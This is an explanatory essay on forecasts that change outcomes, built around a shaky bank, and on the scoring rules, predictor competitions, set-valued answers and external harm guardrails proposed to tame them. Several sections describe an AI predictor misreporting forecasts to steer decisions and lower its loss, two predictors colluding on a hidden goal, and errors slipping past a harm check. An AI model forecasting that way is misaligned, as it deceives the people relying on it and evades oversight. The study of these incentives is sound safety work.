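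Boeken and colleagues point out that climate scientists forecast in this way when they give future temperatures for several levels of pollution. They also show that this approach solves the problem in the pandemic example, in which every possible forecast was wrong. A predictor can say that an outbreak is certain without social distancing and that none will happen with it. Policy makers then impose distancing, there is no outbreak, and both parts of the forecast are right.

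Their 2025 theorem establishes when this is guaranteed to work. Suppose a developer has a causal diagram, which shows what may affect what, but doesn't know how strong the effects are. A correct conditional forecast is certain to exist, whatever those effects are, exactly when the condition separates the forecast from the outcome. Separation means that, according to the diagram, the forecast can give no further information about the outcome once the condition is known. When separation holds, the correct forecast is also unique and doesn't depend on what the predictor announces. Without separation, a correct forecast may still exist, as three do for the shaky bank, but the diagram alone can't guarantee one.

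The share of deposits withdrawn could fail this test in two ways. The forecast might also affect the bank by another route, for example if other banks read it and stop lending to the shaky one. Less obviously, withdrawals and failure might share a hidden cause. Suppose some depositors work at the bank and know about its bad loans. If 20% of the money leaves after a calming forecast, those insiders probably withdrew it because the bank is in deep trouble. If 20% leaves after an alarming forecast, the forecast itself may explain it. The same withdrawal then implies a different chance of failure depending on the forecast, even though the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals.

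Adding more to the condition solves both problems, but makes the forecast harder to use. The supervisor gets a table of answers for different combinations of withdrawals, lending by other banks and what insiders know, and must still judge which row will apply. Asking the predictor how much depositors will withdraw doesn't help, because that also depends on what the predictor announces.

Researchers who forecast Covid-19 cases avoided the difficulty differently. They forecast only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. This approach would be little use for a bank whose depositors can withdraw their money in minutes.

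### The reward for lying about the road not taken

Conditional forecasts are most useful when the reader can choose the condition. Suppose a run on the shaky bank has now begun, and the supervisor asks the predictor how likely the bank is to fail with and without a rescue. The predictor answers 0.30 if the supervisor arranges a rescue and 0.95 if the supervisor does nothing, so the supervisor arranges the rescue. Developers can then grade only the first forecast, since nobody finds out what would have happened without the rescue.

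An honest predictor reports that the bank will fail with probability 0.30 if rescued and 0.95 if not, so the supervisor rescues it. The predictor's expected Brier loss is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. If it instead reports 0.96 for the rescue and keeps the honest 0.95 for doing nothing, the rescue appears to raise the risk slightly, so the supervisor does nothing. The predictor's expected loss falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, but the bank is now more than three times as likely to fail. Because the rescue never happens, no outcome can test the false forecast.

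The lie lowers the predictor's expected loss because it makes the outcome easier to predict. If the rescue would have cut the chance of failure to 0.02, honesty would have had the lower expected loss, 0.0196. In this example, lying has the lower expected loss whenever the rescue would leave the chance of failure between 0.05 and 0.95, so the predictor has an incentive to prevent rescues that would help a lot but aren't nearly certain to succeed.

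Hudson finds the same incentive in the intensive care example, where extra care cuts a patient's chance of dying from 90% to 20%. The predictor does best by reporting a 90% chance of death without the extra care and a higher chance with it. The doctors then withhold the care, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.09 instead of 0.16.

Paying several experts through a market doesn't remove the problem. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed running one prediction market for each option and cancelling the markets for the options not chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a company must choose between solar and wind power. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert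 reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, the solar market is cancelled, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert can expect a profit of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm had proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule for a single predictor can fix this if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier score does. No such rule can guarantee both that the predictor does best by reporting honestly on the option taken and that the decision maker takes the best option.

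Boeken and colleagues prove a related result for a wider range of ways forecasts might influence decisions. A predictor may then gain by misreporting its forecast even for the option that is taken, if honest forecasts would lead to an option whose outcome is hard to predict. Separation guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists, but it doesn't give the predictor a reason to report it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) places these results in a larger family of cases where a forecaster has a stake in what its forecast leads to. In forecasting competitions, for example, winner-take-all prizes encourage extreme forecasts.

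### Paying for honesty

A decision maker can get honest forecasts for every option by sometimes ignoring them. Chen and colleagues prove that this requires taking each option with some probability above zero. The predictor's grade is the usual score for the option taken, divided by the probability of taking it, so rarely chosen options count for more. On average, this grade equals the sum of the predictor's scores on all the options, whatever the decision maker tends to choose. In the bank example, the honest forecasts have a total expected loss of 0.21 + 0.0475 = 0.2575. Reporting 0.96 for the rescue raises that to about 0.69, so the predictor no longer gains by lying.

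The drawback is that the supervisor must sometimes deliberately leave the bank without a rescue. Hudson doubts that people could commit to this when an option is bad enough, or that they would know the exact probability of choosing each option. Making the bad option very rare doesn't help much with training, because developers would need an enormous number of cases before it came up often enough to learn from.

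Another approach is to reward the predictor for good outcomes. If it gets a point whenever the bank survives, it has an incentive to get the supervisor to choose the rescue. Boeken and colleagues show how to add a reward for accuracy without undermining that incentive. The rescue raises the chance of survival by 0.65, so if the accuracy reward is at most 0.60 points, no gain in accuracy can outweigh the loss from the wrong choice. This works if the supervisor knows roughly how much the options differ and can say what counts as a good outcome.

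This seems like a bad trade for a powerful predictor, because it gives the predictor a stake in what happens to the bank, which consequence-invariant training was meant to avoid. The predictor may also sacrifice anything the supervisor forgot to include in the reward. Hudson also notes that the method can fail when an outcome changes what the decision maker wants or their ability to report it.

Boeken and colleagues also suggest removing the bonus for easy questions from the grade. In the expected Brier loss, the squared error (p − q)² plus q(1 − q), only the second term makes steering pay. With n similar banks that received the same forecast f and the same response, and of which a share m failed, developers can estimate the error alone as

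(m − f)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance of failure, even with only two banks. A predictor then neither gains nor loses by making failure more certain. Honest reports and the false 0.96 both have an expected error of zero, because nobody checks the forecast for the rescue. For published forecasts without a condition, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.99 would likewise all have an expected error of zero. A developer would also need pairs of banks similar enough to count as the same case.

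### Setting two predictors against each other

Hudson's remedy is to have two predictors answer the same questions and give each its own score minus the other's. The resulting scores add up to zero, and neither predictor benefits from an easier question because it would raise both of their original scores equally.

The supervisor then uses the more hopeful of the two forecasts for each option and takes the option that looks best. If both predictors are honest, the supervisor rescues the bank and both score zero. Here is what happens when at least one of them isn't:

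| Forecasts | What the supervisor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One reports 0.96 for the rescue, the other is honest | Rescues the bank, relying on the honest 0.30 | The liar finishes 0.44 behind |
| Both report 0.96 for the rescue | Nothing | Both score zero, but either could gain 0.44 by switching to the truth |
| One reports 0.10 for doing nothing, the other is honest | Nothing | The liar finishes 0.72 behind |

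Hudson proves that in any equilibrium, where neither predictor can do better by changing only its own forecasts, the decision maker takes the best option and gets an honest forecast for it. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm, whose result is about a single predictor. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones of this kind can achieve this result for every possible set of preferences. Ordinary grading is therefore unlikely to produce the right incentive by chance, so developers would have to build the competition deliberately.

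The forecast for the option not taken is less reliable. Both predictors could report 0.90 for doing nothing without either losing by it. A very large error is riskier, because the rival might gain by getting the supervisor to choose that option and expose the error. A supervisor who wants honest forecasts for several acceptable options can choose among them at random. With two predictors, this never requires taking an option the supervisor would consider disastrous, as it can with a single predictor.

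The options must also be specific. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants but doesn't say what they would order. By predicting that the diner won't enjoy the meal, a predictor could still lead them to order something cheap. Similarly, "rescue" could mean a small loan, a large loan or a forced sale to another bank, and the predictor might influence which of these the supervisor tries. Specifying every detail makes the list very long, but the supervisor can repeatedly split it in half and discard the worse half, so a thousand options take about ten comparisons.

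Hudson tested this on the simulated decision maker with eight actions described earlier, but trained the models competitively from the start. Each model competed either against an identical copy or against a second, slightly different prediction of its own. Both versions became more accurate about the chosen action and across all eight, and the decision maker's welfare kept rising instead of levelling off as it had before. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, how the decision maker combined the forecasts, and the number of competing predictions.

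That is good evidence that the method works in a small simulation with known probabilities. The main theorems assume that both predictors know the true probabilities, but real predictors would have different gaps in their knowledge. The competition also removes only a reward for lying. If both predictors shared a hidden goal of making the bank fail, they could both report 0.96 for the rescue and give up the 0.44 that either could gain by telling the truth.

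Developers who train only on a frozen record may not need the competition, at least during training, because the predictor's forecasts had no effect on which banks got rescued. In Hudson's experiments, competing against an identical copy had almost the same effect as removing the forecast's influence from training. But a frozen record can still mislead if past supervisors mostly rescued banks they thought they could save. Those banks will have done well partly for that reason, and a predictor that doesn't account for this will overestimate how much the rescues helped. The supervisor needs to know what a rescue would do for this bank, which is harder to predict than what usually happened to rescued banks. The tests on conditional questions suggested that present AI systems may be weak at this.

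### Once the forecast is out

The self-referential question is about what will happen once people have read the answer. Heitzig prefers it for that reason, as do Bengio and colleagues, although earlier work on the same programme suggested counterfactual questions.

The question needs careful wording, because a forecast can be connected with an outcome without causing it. Suppose a predictor writes down a forecast for the shaky bank and locks it in a drawer where nobody will read it. The forecast can't affect the bank, so the chance of failure remains 0.20. But if the predictor is usually accurate, a forecast of 0.90 would be strong evidence that the bank's accounts are terrible. A predictor that treated its own answer as evidence could reason that if it writes 0.90, the bank is probably in trouble, so 0.90 is correct. It could justify 0.05, or almost any other number, in the same way.

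This is why Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to treat the release of a forecast as an intervention, which can change later events but is not evidence about the bank's accounts. For the note in the drawer, the answer is now 0.20 whatever number is written on it. For a public announcement, it is r(q), the reaction function introduced at the start. Heitzig points out that the distinction matters only if the predictor models where its own answer comes from. If a program hands it the numbers, treating them as evidence gives the same result as treating them as interventions.

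A predictor has to learn to reason like this. Bengio and colleagues propose training it on statements marked as interventions, including some generated from small causal diagrams. Developers could also set up harmless situations in which a forecast changes the outcome and add the results to the training data. When the predictor models the effects of releasing a forecast, no training signal may pass back to it through the released number.

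This splits the self-referential question into two parts. "What happens if the system releases 0.20?" has a single answer, 0.32, and the same is true for every other number, so the predictor never has to choose between self-consistent forecasts. It only fills in the table. Code outside it then looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(failure | the system releases q),

where Q is the predictor's probability. At the shaky bank that search finds all three self-consistent forecasts, and the code picks one by its written rule.

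Sometimes no number would be correct once released. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the code could then release the number that comes closest. In the pandemic example, that number is exactly 0.50, which is just too low to trigger social distancing, so the outbreak happens. A forecast of 0.51 would have been slightly less accurate but would have prevented the outbreak.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's cruder way of asking about the real world is to let the predictor choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe, such as yes and no. Everyone reads the answer, so it can still affect the outcome. They recommend the method for questions where the best answer is the same whether or not anybody hears it. It works worst for questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. For example, if the question is whether a shaky bank will fail, the best answer is no when nobody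 hears it, but a trusted "yes" could start a run that makes the bank fail.

The self-referential question gives readers the most useful answer, since it describes the world they will live in. But it is also the most demanding, because the predictor must predict how people would respond to every number it might release. Most of those numbers will never be released, so, as Heitzig notes, no outcome will show whether those predictions were right. And because the predictor must work out which number would ruin the bank, this question depends more on consequence-invariant training than the counterfactual one does.

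### Matching the question to the reader

The supervisor can ask more than one question. In private, she can use the counterfactual forecast of 0.20 to see that the bank is in danger, and conditional forecasts for a loan, a sale and doing nothing to help decide how to respond. Neither kind would be good to announce. The 0.20 would frighten depositors, and a table showing that the bank will almost certainly fail if they withdraw 54% of their money might encourage each of them to withdraw first.

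If the supervisor has to tell the public something, the forecast should account for its own effect. The predictor can show which forecasts would still be correct after the announcement, but for the shaky bank they range from a very low chance of failure to near certainty.

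## Choosing among several forecasts that would each come true

When the supervisor asks what will happen to the shaky bank once the forecast is public, any of three answers would be correct if announced, so the predictor needs a way to choose among them. Choosing the least harmful one requires a judgement about which outcomes are bad. Developers who don't want to build that judgement into the system would prefer a neutral rule, and the obvious one is to announce the forecast expected to get the best grade.

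### Letting the score decide

At the shaky bank, a predictor following this rule forecasts 0.99 and causes the run. That forecast is at least correct once published. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the best-scoring forecast is usually incorrect once published, even when only one self-consistent forecast exists and the predictor knows it.

If an event has the reaction function r(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.4, since 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.4.

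| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.172 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A predictor that optimizes its expected score forecasts that the event is impossible, even though its own estimate of the probability is 1 in 25. The false forecast adds only 0.0016 to its expected loss, while the greater certainty about the outcome reduces that loss by about 0.2.

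Raising the true chance by two percentage points at every forecast can reverse the result, making a very unlikely event very likely. If the reaction function becomes 0.9p + 0.06, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, and the best-scoring report is 1, which makes the true chance 0.96.

Treutlein and Hudson explain the incentive through betting in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an essay that grew into the paper with Oesterheld. Grading a forecaster with a proper scoring rule is equivalent to offering a trader contracts at a range of prices, each paying $1 if the event happens. A trader with no influence over the event buys every contract priced below the probability they assign to it, so the price at which they stop reveals their belief. But a trader whose purchases make the event more likely will overpay for one more contract, because buying it raises the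 value of all the contracts they already own.

For the Brier score, any best report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − r(p) = s × (p − 0.5),

where s is the slope of the reaction function at p. The left side is the error in the forecast. It is zero only if the reaction function is flat at that point or the forecast is exactly 0.5. The shaky bank is an exception of this kind, because its reaction function is flat around 0.99. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such exceptions are rare. If smooth reaction functions vary at random in a reasonable way, the probability that the best report between 0 and 1 is also self-consistent is zero.

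Even a weak influence can cause a serious error. Suppose r(p) = 0.25p + 0.15, so each point in the forecast adds only a quarter of a point to the true chance. The self-consistent forecast is 0.20, but the best-scoring one is 0.05, which makes the true chance about 0.16. People who rely on that forecast will think the risk is less than a third of its real size.

With the Brier score, the error is never more than half the steepest slope of the reaction function. The logarithmic score roughly halves that limit, but in the example with a slope of 0.9, it still leads to a forecast of about 0.01 when the true chance is about 0.05. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated questions with five possible outcomes, using 948 random linear reaction functions. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10 and was above 0.138 in a quarter of cases.

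The forecast's error can be small even when its effect on the world is large. In the first example, the forecast of 0 is only four points from the truth, but 40 points from the self-consistent forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for any strictly proper scoring rule, the distance from the self-consistent forecast can get arbitrarily close to 100 points when the slope is just below 1. Someone who compared the predictor's forecasts with how often the events happened would still find them fairly accurate.

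### Repairing the score

For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules bring the highest-scoring report as close to self-consistency as developers like. Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules whose penalty for an error grows exponentially with the probability. To keep the error within one percentage point when the slope of the event's probability against the forecast can reach 0.9, such a rule has to penalise the same small error about three million times more near a probability of 2/3 than near 1/2. A predictor trained this way might learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any scoring rule with the same guarantee has a similar imbalance, and that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for three or more outcomes.

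In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier found a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. The result is for a model that includes audits, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that it covers only particular forms of reaction function.

These repairs make the forecast more honest, but some honest forecasts still score better than others. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, for any self-consistent forecast, every strictly proper scoring rule gives a higher expected score to all the self-consistent forecasts above it, all those below it, or both. The middle forecast for the bank, 0.14, can therefore never have the highest expected score. They also show that developers can choose a rule that favours either outcome. One such rule gives the predictor 1 − p² points if the bank survives and −(1 − p)² points if it fails. The three self-consistent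 forecasts, 0.02, 0.14 and 0.99, then have expected scores of 0.96, 0.74 and 0.0001, so the predictor announces 0.02 and the bank is probably safe.

This rule is the Brier score with a bonus of one point when the bank survives. It is still strictly proper, because a predictor whose forecasts don't influence the outcome can't affect the bonus. But choosing this rule means deciding that the bank should survive, and a neutral rule was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

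A predictor that treats the outcome's probability as fixed while it chooses a forecast, like the one Treutlein and Hudson prefer, has no reason to give a less honest forecast to make the outcome more certain. With r(p) = 0.9p + 0.04, its repeated forecasts approach 0.4 from any starting point, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each round. Oesterheld and colleagues show that the price in a prediction market also settles close to a self-consistent forecast if every trader is small, because no trader can gain much by moving the outcome.

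Self-consistent forecasts are more honest than the best-scoring ones, but they aren't always better for people. The dishonest forecast of 0 leads to a 4% chance of the event, while the honest forecast of 40% leads to a 40% chance. The dishonest forecast is therefore better if the event is a bank failure, but the honest one is far better if the event is a patient's recovery.

### How bad a self-confirming forecast can be

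Armstrong argued in 2019 that self-confirming forecasts can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes. For example, a donor might write a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 and ask it to predict the final donation, which can be anything from £0 to £2,000,000. If the donor then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction, within those limits, the only prediction that can come true is £0. If the new cheque is for £1 more than the prediction, the only one that can come true is £2,000,000.

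Neither the original million nor the size of the adjustment affects either answer. A penny has the same effect as a pound, because even a tiny adjustment moves the self-consistent forecast to the end of the range if it goes in the same direction at every point. If the donor could also fine the charity, the only accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine.

Armstrong accepts that real donors don't behave like this and that most forecasts only nudge people. He is more worried about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company. If the answer is $10 million, the owner may cancel every project except a very risky one, which then has enough money to succeed. Either forecast could come true,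 although neither has much to do with how the company was doing before.

This worry is weaker if, as Hudson and Treutlein hope, people will drop a plan when a forecast shows it ending badly for them. They add that selecting for forecasts that look good may be less dangerous here than usual, because a forecast only has to look good enough for people to go along with it. If a more attractive forecast wouldn't make them act any more strongly, the predictor gains nothing by making it more attractive.

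This protects people only when they can see that their own action causes the bad result and can avoid it by acting differently. The company's owner treats the forecast of zero as news about a hidden problem, and doesn't realise that closing the company makes the forecast true. The argument is also weak for panics such as a bank run, where each person does better by withdrawing their money early.

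### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig proposes that the predictor report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one self-consistent forecast. In his example, a start-up founder asks about her chance of success. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are each self-consistent, and her chance is 0.4 if the predictor declines to answer. Announcing any single number would influence her future for reasons that didn't come from her question.

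A simple requirement would be that the chance of success after the founder hears the set must lie somewhere in the set. Heitzig gives three reasons why this is too weak:

- There is no smallest set that passes. The set containing only 0.1 passes, and so does the set containing only 0.9, so somebody would still have to choose between them.
- It doesn't cover a founder who hears "0.1 or 0.9", decides to believe 0.9, and acts on that.
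- The full range from 0 to 1 always passes, although it tells her nothing.

He therefore requires strong self-consistency. Write f(C) for the true chance when people take the set C as their answer. A set C is strongly self-consistent if

C = { f(C′) : C′ is any part of C }.

A strongly self-consistent set contains exactly the chances that could result if people adopted some part of it. One such part is the empty set, which Heitzig interprets as the predictor refusing to answer. Every strongly self-consistent set therefore contains the baseline, which is the chance of the event when no forecast is given.

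By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, there is always a smallest strongly self-consistent set. Let F(C) be the set of all chances that could result from subsets of C. Adding numbers to C adds subsets, so F(C) never shrinks. Let M be the set of numbers shared by every C that contains its own F(C), such as the full range from 0 to 1. M lies inside each such C, so F(M) lies inside F(C), and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every such C, F(M) lies inside M. Then F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is itself one of the sets that contain their own F, and M lies inside it. M and F(M) are therefore equal, which makes M strongly self-consistent. M is the smallest such set because every strongly self-consistent set contains its own F and so contains M.

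There is only one smallest set, so the predictor has nothing left to choose. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary forecast. Unlike the older proofs that a self-consistent forecast exists, this proof doesn't require the reaction function to be continuous.

To calculate the founder's answer, Heitzig has to specify how she reacts to sets as well as to single numbers. He assumes she responds to the middle of the range and that ambiguity pulls her back towards her baseline of 0.4. If she hears the range 0.1 to 0.9, her chance ends up at about 0.41. The smallest strongly self-consistent set then contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus isolated values such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because her baseline is below the unstable forecast at 0.8, so repeated forecasts starting from 0.4 drift down towards 0.1.

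Leaving out two forecasts that would come true seems biased against optimistic outcomes, so Heitzig also offers an even-handed version. It is the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent single forecast. For the founder, it runs from 0.10 to 0.90. He leaves open which version is better, so whoever builds the system has to decide. That choice determines whether the founder hears that success might be likely.

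### From the baseline to the equilibrium

The founder's patchy set would be awkward to publish, so Heitzig also considers answers that must be intervals. He proves that the smallest strongly self-consistent interval runs from the baseline to the self-consistent forecast that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly updating. This holds if the reaction function is continuous and never decreases, and if announcing an interval never pushes the true chance outside the chances that announcing the single numbers in it would produce.

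For the shaky bank, the updates climb from 0.20 to 0.99, so the predictor announces "0.20 to 0.99". If depositors react to the lowest number, 0.20, the chance of failure rises to 0.32. If they react to the middle of the range, about 0.60, it rises to 0.99. Any reaction that meets Heitzig's second condition leads to a chance of failure between 0.32 and 0.99, which is worse than the 0.20 chance if the predictor stays silent.

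The interval is also less informative than it looks. It includes 0.20 only because a refusal to answer counts as one of the possible readings, and the numbers between 0.20 and 0.32 only to fill the gap. None of these numbers can be the true chance once the interval is public.

The same method gives very different results for other examples from earlier sections. The interval formula doesn't apply to the last two, because their reaction functions fall as the forecast rises, but the smallest interval for each is still easy to work out.

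| Example | Chance if nothing is published | Interval to announce | True chance after announcing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaky bank | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.99 | 0.32 to 0.99 |
| Slightly healthier bank | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Measles | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.38 |
| Pandemic and social distancing | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |

In the pandemic example, no single forecast could be correct. An interval can be a valid answer, but here it runs from 0 to 1, which is uninformative about the chance of an outbreak. Without the restriction to intervals, the answer would be "either exactly 0 or exactly 1", from which policy makers could at least learn that the outcome depends entirely on their response.

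The announcement helps the healthier bank and the town with measles, and it harms the shaky bank. The two banks have the same depositors, and their baselines differ by only seven points. The dividing line is the unstable forecast of 0.14. With a baseline of 0.13 the predictor announces 0.02 to 0.13, and with a baseline of 0.15 it announces 0.15 to 0.99, so an estimate two points too high could start a run. Heitzig thinks the jump belongs there because the path of repeated forecasts changes direction at that point. He rejects extending the interval to the nearest stable forecast instead, since announcing that interval could push people towards a different stable forecast.

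The even-handed version wouldn't save the shaky bank either, because it would announce a range of 0.02 to 0.99, and depositors who reacted to the middle of that range would still cause a run.

Heitzig's second condition may also fail for banks. Depositors might find a wide range more frightening than any single number in it, because they would infer that even the experts don't know. The condition fails in his own founder example because ambiguity changes the founder's behaviour, which makes her set patchy.

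### Who narrows the set down

Under Heitzig's method, the predictor no longer chooses between self-consistent forecasts, but the shaky bank's depositors still have to decide whether to withdraw their money. Strong self-consistency allows them to settle on any part of the interval. A careful depositor will focus on 0.99, and a newspaper with room for one number will probably print it. A supervisor who wants to reassure people could emphasise 0.20. Whichever of these figures prevails, the resulting chance of failure lies inside the interval, so the forecast is valid.

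Arguably, people should make this choice instead of the predictor. But the depositors don't make it together. Each guesses how the others will read the interval, and all of them have seen that it includes near-certain failure. Whoever writes the headline may have the most influence, despite having no particular responsibility for the bank.

The predictor also keeps some indirect influence over the answer. In Heitzig's design, it estimates how people would react to each hypothetical announcement, and a search outside the predictor uses those estimates to find the set. Suppose the predictor estimates the effect of announcing 0.13 for the healthier bank as 0.15, when the correct figure is 0.11. The search then continues upwards through 0.17 and 0.23 to 0.99, and the announcement changes from "0.02 to 0.13" to "0.13 to 0.99". Depositors who react to the middle of that range cause a run. The mistaken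 estimate is never tested, because nobody announced 0.13 on its own and the bank's failure is consistent with the published range.

Heitzig's safeguard grades the predictor only on accuracy and lets no training signal pass back through the search's choice of answer. That removes the reward for distorting the estimates, but the predictor could still distort them to pursue a goal of its own, or get them wrong by mistake.

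Heitzig presents the method as a possible tie-breaking rule for the code that chooses what to release in Bengio and colleagues' design. He notes that their code releases a single output, while his method produces a set. If the code must publish one number, someone still has to write a rule for picking it from the interval. For the shaky bank, the interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99, and no number in it is a good choice. Even publishing 0.20 leaves the bank with a 0.32 chance of failing, and the forecast that would calm depositors, 0.02, is outside the interval.

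## Deciding whether to publish: a harm check outside the predictor

Neither the Brier score nor the smallest set-valued answer leads to 0.02, the forecast that keeps the shaky bank open. Bengio and colleagues propose a design that can find it. Their predictor may forecast what its answers would cause, but consequence-invariant training never rewards it for those effects. Code outside the predictor decides what to release and may take consequences into account. This design is the main candidate for a middle option that avoids causing a bank run by accident without selecting forecasts because they would cause one.

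### From a question to a release

The predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which would make it hard to carry a plan across many answers. Bengio and colleagues call the code around the predictor the scaffold. The scaffold also uses a predictor as a guardrail, to estimate how likely a named harm is if a particular answer goes out.

For the shaky bank, the scaffold would work like this:

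1. It finds the numbers that would still be correct after release: 0.02, 0.14 and 0.99.
2. It picks one of them by a written rule.
3. It asks the guardrail how likely the harm is if that number goes out, and how likely it is if nothing does.
4. If releasing the number adds too much risk, it returns "no prediction" instead, which can also trigger a fallback, such as alerting a member of staff.

For step 2, Bengio and colleagues would accept a rule that selects the number closest to self-consistency, or one based on calibration against old records. They also allow the scaffold to choose the candidate with the lowest predicted harm, but don't require it.

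That option matters here because all three forecasts for the bank are exactly self-consistent, so closeness to self-consistency can't distinguish them. If the tie-breaking rule picked 0.99, the guardrail would block it and depositors would hear nothing. The guardrail can only block a forecast, not replace it, so depositors get the calming forecast only if the tie-breaking rule is designed to select it.

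### The shaky bank in log-odds

The guardrail's test uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a chance of 0.20 means odds of 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The scaffold withholds a forecast q when

log-odds(harm after releasing q) − log-odds(harm after silence) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that people set in advance. Suppose the harm is the bank's failure within a month and the threshold is 0.5.

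| Announcement | True chance of failure afterwards | Change in log-odds compared with silence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −2.51 | May go out |
| 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.43 | May go out |
| 0.20 | 0.32 | +0.63 | Withheld |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | +5.98 | Withheld |

A threshold of 0.5 allows the odds of failure to rise by about 65%, which for this bank means a probability of failure of up to about 0.29. The check therefore blocks the score-maximising forecast of 0.99. It would also block the forecast of 0.20 that a consequence-blind predictor would announce, provided the guardrail itself can forecast how depositors will react.

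If the scaffold selects the least harmful self-consistent forecast, it announces 0.02, and the bank's chance of failing drops from 0.20 to 0.02. Here the harm is the forecast event itself, so the rule amounts to announcing the lowest self-consistent probability.

The rule works less well in two earlier examples. In the town with measles, the scaffold announces the self-consistent forecast of 0.36, which passes the check because silence would leave the chance of an outbreak at 0.50. Announcing 0.50 would protect the town better, but the scaffold doesn't evaluate that option because the number would be wrong once published.

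In the pandemic example, the guardrail allows the forecast of 0.50, which makes an outbreak certain, because an outbreak is also certain if no forecast is published. The guardrail checks only for added harm, so it doesn't detect missed chances to do good, such as announcing 0.51.

The bank example probably also overstates what a calming forecast can achieve. Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*, used language models to search historical newspapers and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934. Strong banks suffered runs too, especially after bad news about the economy, but they usually survived by demonstrating their strength, getting help from other banks or temporarily suspending withdrawals. As in the older studies that Biggs reviewed, runs typically led to failure only at weak banks. The shaky bank in the example is weak,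 so a real bank like it might well fail a few months later even if its depositors stayed calm.

### What can slip past the check

A threshold on the change in log-odds allows a much smaller rise in probability for rare harms than for common ones. An answer that raises the chance of a disaster from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. An answer that raises the chance from 50% to 62% adds 0.49 and is published. That strictness may suit catastrophes, but it would be odd for everyday harms, so developers would probably need a different threshold for each kind.

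Small increases can also add up. Suppose four forecasts about the same bank each add 0.4 to the log-odds of failure. Each passes on its own, but if their effects accumulate, the chance of failure rises from 0.20 to 0.55. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit, on the harm that the system adds over its whole period of use. They acknowledge that a system can pass the first test every time and still exceed the second limit. They suggest giving the system a risk budget to use across its releases, but leave the details to future work.

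If the predictor estimates a 0.28 chance of failure after a forecast of 0.20 is announced, when the correct figure is 0.32, the check calculates added log-odds of 0.44 and allows publication. An error of four percentage points is therefore enough to let through a forecast that the check should have blocked. Bengio and colleagues recommend a threshold low enough to allow for such errors.

Heitzig suggests that the guardrail use a range of estimates, so that the scaffold can release a forecast, withhold it or defer. If the chance of failure after the announcement could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.40, the added log-odds are between 0.29 and 0.98. The threshold falls inside that range, so the scaffold could pass the decision to a person.

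Developers could also get a second estimate from a simulation like the one in *Bank Run, Interrupted*, where a language model plays a representative population of depositors. The simulated depositors see a viral post that spreads panic, then one of several randomly assigned messages from their bank. The study checks their responses against human benchmarks and feeds the withdrawal rates into a model of how panic spreads. Direct, personal messages with strong reassurance substantially reduced the simulated depositors' intention to withdraw.

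A scaffold could test a forecast on simulated depositors before real ones read it. But if the simulation and the predictor were trained on similar data, they may make the same mistakes. A tool that finds the most calming message is also a tool for persuasion, so developers would have to keep its results out of the predictor's training.

### Who decides what counts as harm

In this design, people choose the harm that the guardrail checks for, and their choice can affect whether the scaffold publishes a forecast. For the shaky bank, "the bank fails within a month" seems reasonable. But if the bank's loans are so bad that it will fail next year anyway, a forecast of 0.02 keeps it open while new customers deposit their savings, and more people lose money. If the harm were "depositors lose their savings", the same scaffold might not publish the forecast.

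Bengio and colleagues don't try to settle such questions. They say that a definition of harm that held up under strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is good enough here, because it affects only the guardrail and nobody trains the predictor to pursue it. If the wording is ambiguous, the predictor should also give some weight to the more dangerous readings, which makes the scaffold more cautious.

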